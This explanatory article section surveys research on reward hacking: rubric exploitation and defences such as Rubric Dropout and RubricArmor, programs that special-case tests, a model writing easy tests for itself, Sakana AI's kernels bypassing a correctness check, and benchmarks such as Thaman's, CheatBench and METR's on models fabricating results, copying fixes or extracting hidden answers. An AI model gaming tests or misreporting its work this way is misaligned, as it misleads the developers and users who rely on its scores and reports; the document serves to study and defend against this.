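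The measure works because the original model could already follow a rubric it was shown. In medicine, the panel gave its rubric-guided responses a score of 0.75, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing the rubric. The gap therefore compares the policy with a better version of itself, and the training judge's mistakes don't affect the result.

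The rubric's omissions affect the gap, because the better version is better only at satisfying the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel without a rubric preferred the original model at the end, even though the gap had kept improving throughout.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric with a template, such as a tidy bulleted summary that satisfies "well organized" on every prompt. Another remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, typically 30 to 50 per cent, so no single criterion earns reward every time. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

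Dropping criteria at random doesn't change which responses do well on average, but it adds noise, especially when a response's advantage rests on a single criterion. Suppose two responses both beat their group by 10 points, one through a criterion worth 10 and the other through ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of dropping out, both keep an average lead of 5. The standard deviation of that lead is √(0.25 × 10²) = 5 for the first response and √(0.25 × 10 × 1²) ≈ 1.6 for the second. Broad improvement therefore gives training a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. The same reasoning implies that dropout would do little against a template that satisfies many criteria at once.

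GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, provided the reference check on separate test prompts. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same responses climbed to 72 per cent. The table shows reference scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, late in training.

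| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50 per cent dropout, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. At 60 per cent dropout, the medical score was slightly worse than with none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer.

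Rubrics often contain repeated criteria, so when one copy is dropped, another can still reward the same trick. Dropping each criterion independently with 50 per cent probability removes both copies of a pair only a quarter of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so both copies are removed half the time. Yang and colleagues report that this raised reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

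Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per setting. The exception is 50 per cent dropout on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues ran twice, getting average scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The score without dropout was 23.2, so one run improved by 3 points and the other did not improve. The 2.8-point gain for Block Dropout comes from the same model, and comparing the earlier run of each method instead gives a loss of 1.1 points. The medical improvements could therefore be due to chance. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it too comes from a single pair of runs.

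### Attacking a rubric before training on it

Neither early stopping nor dropout fixes a bad criterion, and language models write many criteria. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs used rubrics from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence reported no prevention trials and gave no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%" on one criterion, reasoning that no trials meant no effect. Under that rubric, a false answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no probability scored 36.

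In the full test, a language model wrote a rubric for each task without any hint that the question was unanswerable. Another model, the attacker, read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible, honest or not. The rubric counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as well as a prepared honest one and also broke the task's rules, such as a ban on invented probabilities. Across eleven rubric-writing models, attackers exploited the rubrics on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 tasks.

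These percentages depend heavily on which model checks the rules. Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, and the exploitation rate rose from 33 per cent to 76 per cent with one replacement and 67 per cent with another. Rubrics written directly from the rules were never exploited in 45 harder tasks, but that was close to guaranteed because the checker used the same rules.

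Without an attacker, the rubrics did much better. In a small test, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 questions. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and the highest-scoring answer was always honest. The other five questions had no honest answers. Picking the best of five answers is very mild pressure compared with thousands of training steps, so this doesn't show that the rubrics would be safe in training.

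Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use an attacker to improve rubrics before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes a response that should earn full marks despite a serious flaw.
2. The rubric's judge confirms the full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the flaw.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
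4. The revision stands if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the repaired one also checks the location.

The researchers compared rubrics using pairs of responses where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the strongest alternative and 70.1 per cent for rubrics a model wrote in one go. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed responses.

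They then trained three small models on about 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. On one test that corrects for response length, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 28.9 to 33.6 per cent with RubricArmor and to 32.4 per cent with the best alternative. Because padding is a common way to exploit a rubric, Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat RubricArmor's better results on length-corrected tests as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

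After a repair like the Paris one, a response can still misstate the city's population or name the wrong river. The rubric can catch an error only if the attacker has thought of it and the quality judge, another language model, has recognised it as an error.

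## Programs that pass the tests without doing the task

A test script runs a program on a few chosen inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and sometimes measures how long the program takes. This requires no interpretation, whereas a judge applying a rubric can misread an answer. Test scripts are also inexpensive to run and give consistent results, which makes them a popular source of reward for models that write code. But they don't show how the program would behave on other inputs or how it arrived at its outputs.

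### Five triangles

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' programming problems, a program receives the lengths of a triangle's three sides. It must return True if the triangle is isosceles, meaning that at least two sides are equal, and False otherwise.

The table uses invented tests and programs. Program A checks only whether the first two sides are equal. Program B returns True for three triangles copied from the tests and False for everything else.

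| Sides | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5 | True | True | True |
| 5, 5, 2 | True | True | True |
| 4, 4, 4 | True | True | True |
| 3, 4, 5 | False | False | False |
| 5, 6, 7 | False | False | False |
| 6, 6, 1 (not in the tests) | True | True | **False** |
| 5, 3, 3 (not in the tests) | True | **False** | **False** |

Both programs pass all five tests, so they earn the same reward as a correct program. Program A could be an honest mistake. Program B is *special-casing*, where the code contains answers to particular tests instead of a method for finding them. Both would fail a sixth test with sides 5, 3 and 3, but a model that could read that test could add the triangle to Program B's list.

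### An exam set by the candidate

Farquhar and colleagues, whose MONA method stopped an agent from blocking a camera, also tried it on a model that wrote its own tests. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked in two steps:

1. It wrote ten tests for a problem. A frozen copy of the same model gave each test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was.
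2. It wrote a program. The reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

The researchers left coverage out of the reward to imitate an overseer who can assess only part of the work. For the triangle problem, the model could write ten tests that all use isosceles triangles. Every test is valid and correct, so the set gets full marks, but a program that always returns True passes all ten.

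Farquhar and colleagues call the penalty for long code small, but it typically subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0 from the reward of 1 for passing every test. A 300-character program that passes ten varied tests gets a reward of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A program that always returns True needs about 43 characters, so it gets 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if the tests are easy enough for it to pass. A model can therefore get a higher reward by writing easy tests, even when it could have solved the problem properly.

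Easy tests increase the reward only in the second step, so ordinary training reinforces writing them and MONA doesn't. To compare the two methods, the researchers also ran the finished programs on tests that the model hadn't written.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reward, based on the model's own tests | higher | lower |
| Score on the held-out tests | lower | higher |

The scores appear as curves from ten runs of each method, which show the direction of the difference more clearly than its exact size. A developer who saw only the measured reward would have picked the agent that was worse at programming.

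The held-out tests also have flaws. Another Gemini model wrote them, ten to twenty for each of the 1,149 problems. To remove ambiguous problems, the researchers generated 20 solutions to each problem and kept only those problems for which one pattern of passes and failures was clearly the most common. This filtering doesn't guarantee that every expected answer is right, but the model in training had no influence over these tests.

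Training also started from an unusual prompt. It began "You are a bad programmer" and asked for "an incorrect solution", because Gemini was already so good at such problems that training had little to add. According to Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary training leads to easy tests without this prompt too. MONA still avoids them in that case, but its model doesn't learn anything new. The trick therefore earns reward even without the prompt, though the prompt may have made it easier to find, since a model that is trying to fail probably writes poor tests more often.

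### The fastest kernel does nothing

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write *kernels*, small programs that run calculations on a graphics card. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

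Within days, an outside reader tested the kernels and found cheating in some of them. Sakana AI wrote in its correction, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), that its approach can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) adds that outside analysis had failed to verify the claimed speed-ups.

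A search for speed is especially likely to find a gap of this type, because skipping the work is almost always faster than doing it. Suppose the standard kernel takes 1 millisecond. A well-written replacement might take half a millisecond, a speed-up of 2, while a kernel that skips the calculation might take a hundredth of a millisecond, a speed-up of 100. If the correctness check fails to reject that kernel, it ranks first.

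Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a collection of kernel-writing tasks, describes one way for an empty kernel to pass. The evaluation code reads the output from reused memory, which may still hold the right answer from an earlier calculation. Sakana AI's evaluation may have had a similar gap. In other cases from the same collection, the model calls an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel, or writes a kernel and never uses it. Comparing outputs can't reveal either problem, because the output is correct.

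The AI CUDA Engineer used *evolutionary optimization*, in which a system generates many variants, keeps those that score best and builds new variants from them. Selecting the highest-scoring kernels was enough to produce this result, without training the language models on the flawed score.

### Using a gap and changing the test

Program B exploits a gap in the tests without changing them. A model with access to the test file could instead change an expected answer to match what its program returns. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) classifies the first as special-casing and the second as *tampering*, which covers any change to the code or settings that do the measuring. Write-protecting the test file prevents tampering with it but doesn't stop a model from writing a program like Program B.

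The benchmark gives models realistic jobs with several steps, such as searching server logs or training a small prediction model. Each job can be done honestly but also offers shortcuts. In one episode, a model had to prepare data, train a predictor and report its accuracy. The checker confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a file for the predictor existed. The model read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file, exploiting a gap in the checker without altering it. In another episode, a model that had to speed up some code considered tampering with the timing run by changing the number of repetitions, which would have improved the reported speed-up without making the code much faster.

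Thaman tested 13 models. The hard versions of the tasks had more data and tighter limits but offered the same shortcuts.

| Share of runs with an exploit | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models took shortcuts at a higher rate on hard tasks. A successful honest solution typically took 12 tool calls on a standard task and 23 on a hard one, so shortcuts saved more work on the hard tasks. This fits the argument that training favours whichever rewarded behaviour is easier to find.

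The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training. Afterwards, V3 learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. The difference in their behavior is the benchmark's best evidence that reinforcement learning encourages such exploits, although their later training also differed in other ways.

Some caution is needed with the lowest rates. Thaman ran each model on ten instances of each of four kinds of job, with six steps per instance, or 60 steps per kind. A single exploit in 60 steps is a rate of 1.7 per cent, and adding all 35 of a model's longer chained runs would still leave it at about 1 per cent. V3's rates for the four kinds of job range from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, which is too low for them to be simple shares of a sample that size. The gap between 0.6 and 13.9 per cent is much too large to depend on this discrepancy.

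More recent models show the same variety. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. In half of these tasks, one test required a wrong answer, as if a test of the triangle script required True for sides 3, 4 and 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of all the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent. The models could edit the test file, but every pass came from special-casing. In the other half, the tests contradicted one another, so a single special case couldn't satisfy them, and no model passed any of them.

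Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an obviously broken test can lead a model to treat the task as something to repair. Their own tasks appear solvable and make clear that the user expects independent work. In the software category, the model must fix a fault in a program, and it cheats if it looks for the existing fix in the project's history. A test script can't detect this because the copied fix works.

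| Share of tasks with a cheating attempt | Software | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |

The overall figure also includes a flattery score, which isn't strictly a share of tasks. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing fix but cheated in every task that asked it to do tedious arithmetic without code, so a clean record on one kind of task is evidently a poor predictor of behavior on another.

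Rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) judged 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking, several times the highest standard rate in Thaman's study. But the researchers had planted shortcuts in its machine-learning tasks.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods (METR, 2026).

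| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, cheats in five and fails in three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 40 per cent (two out of five) if they are left out, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Only the last rate exceeds the 50 per cent that defines the time horizon. If many long tasks give similar results, the way cheats are counted changes the estimated time horizon.

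Counting cheats as failures assumes the model would have failed every time without cheating, which is probably too harsh. Counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider the result of any of these three rules a robust measurement. Other benchmark scores METR had from OpenAI suggested that the model wasn't significantly more capable than its strongest rivals. The usual rule's result of 11.3 hours is consistent with this, since it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

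METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers, so hiding tests helps only if the model can't access them.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more about a future model that appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a lower cheating rate is reassuring only if someone can check how the developer achieved it. METR says this check would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally have. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

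### Does the model represent its grader?

A model can exploit a test without any concept of a grader, just as the robot hand could hover in front of a ball without any concept of a rater. But some recent models seem to take the grader into account. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and they seem mainly to have been trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

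In Thaman's benchmark, models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits, often mentioning what the checker looked for. These justifications are some evidence of why the models acted as they did, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its action, and the other 28 per cent of exploits had no such explanation.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used a more direct test. Like moving the raters' camera after training the robot hand, it changes something about the evaluator and checks whether the behaviour follows:

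1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which state that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. Train the other copy on documents that state the reverse.
4. Give both copies a programming task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model might not believe claims made in a prompt, or might recognise the prompt as a test. They applied the method to two versions of OpenAI's o3, one saved early in a reinforcement learning run and one saved late.

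| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Told that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| **Difference** | **16 points** | **78 points** |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second row, where the leadership prefers a finished task. Both versions broke it less often there, and the difference was much larger for the late version. The late version's 87 per cent was also close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so it had apparently been acting all along as if finishing the task was what mattered.

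In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that beliefs about a grader can change what a model does. They don't show how the released version of o3 behaves, because the training run left out safety training. The increase during training also varied from one evaluation to another. A model can also write Program B out of habit, without any belief about a grader.

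### Hidden tests and added instructions

Thaman also repeated the benchmark with better protection. The tests checked each step and rejected badly formatted output, the models could read fewer files and couldn't change the ones used for grading, and some intermediate values varied at random. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks the models solved hardly changed (83.2 per cent before and 82.8 after). No single measure reduced exploits nearly as much as the combination. On their own, stricter boundaries around the grader cut them by 41.5 per cent and restricted file access by 36.9 per cent.

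Hidden checks can also make models more likely to take shortcuts. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits rose sharply in chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or criteria the model can't access. Thaman suggests that models turn to shortcuts when they can't confirm that their own work is right. The extra work in longer chains would not by itself explain why the rate levelled off at six and seven steps. Even if models try a shortcut more often, a hidden test can still prevent it from being rewarded in training.

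Restricting access to existing answers can lower scores considerably. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, blocked access to project histories and limited internet use in a coding benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. Some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate research rather than from preventing cheating.

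*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* proposes random tests that an honest program can't pass every time, so that a score far above the honest maximum is evidence of cheating. Suppose the correct answer to each of 20 tests is heads or tails, chosen at random. An honest program will get about ten right and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20. A model with a perfect score has almost certainly seen the answers. The method would catch a program that copies the expected answers, but not one that makes an ordinary mistake on inputs that nobody tests.

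Instructions can also help. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 impossible tasks several times, adding one sentence to its instructions each time.

| Message of the added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Don't special-case the tests | 1 |

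The model still solved the ordinary versions of the tasks about as often as before. The most effective sentence didn't mention monitoring, so the warnings may have worked partly by making clear that the user wouldn't want a special case. But a developer can only write such a precise ban after thinking of the trick. The result also comes from one model on one kind of task.

Broader instructions have had less consistent effects. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that emphasised valid results reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the model's own work often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to submit its own work. Models that voiced suspicion of an honesty test cheated no less than the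 others.
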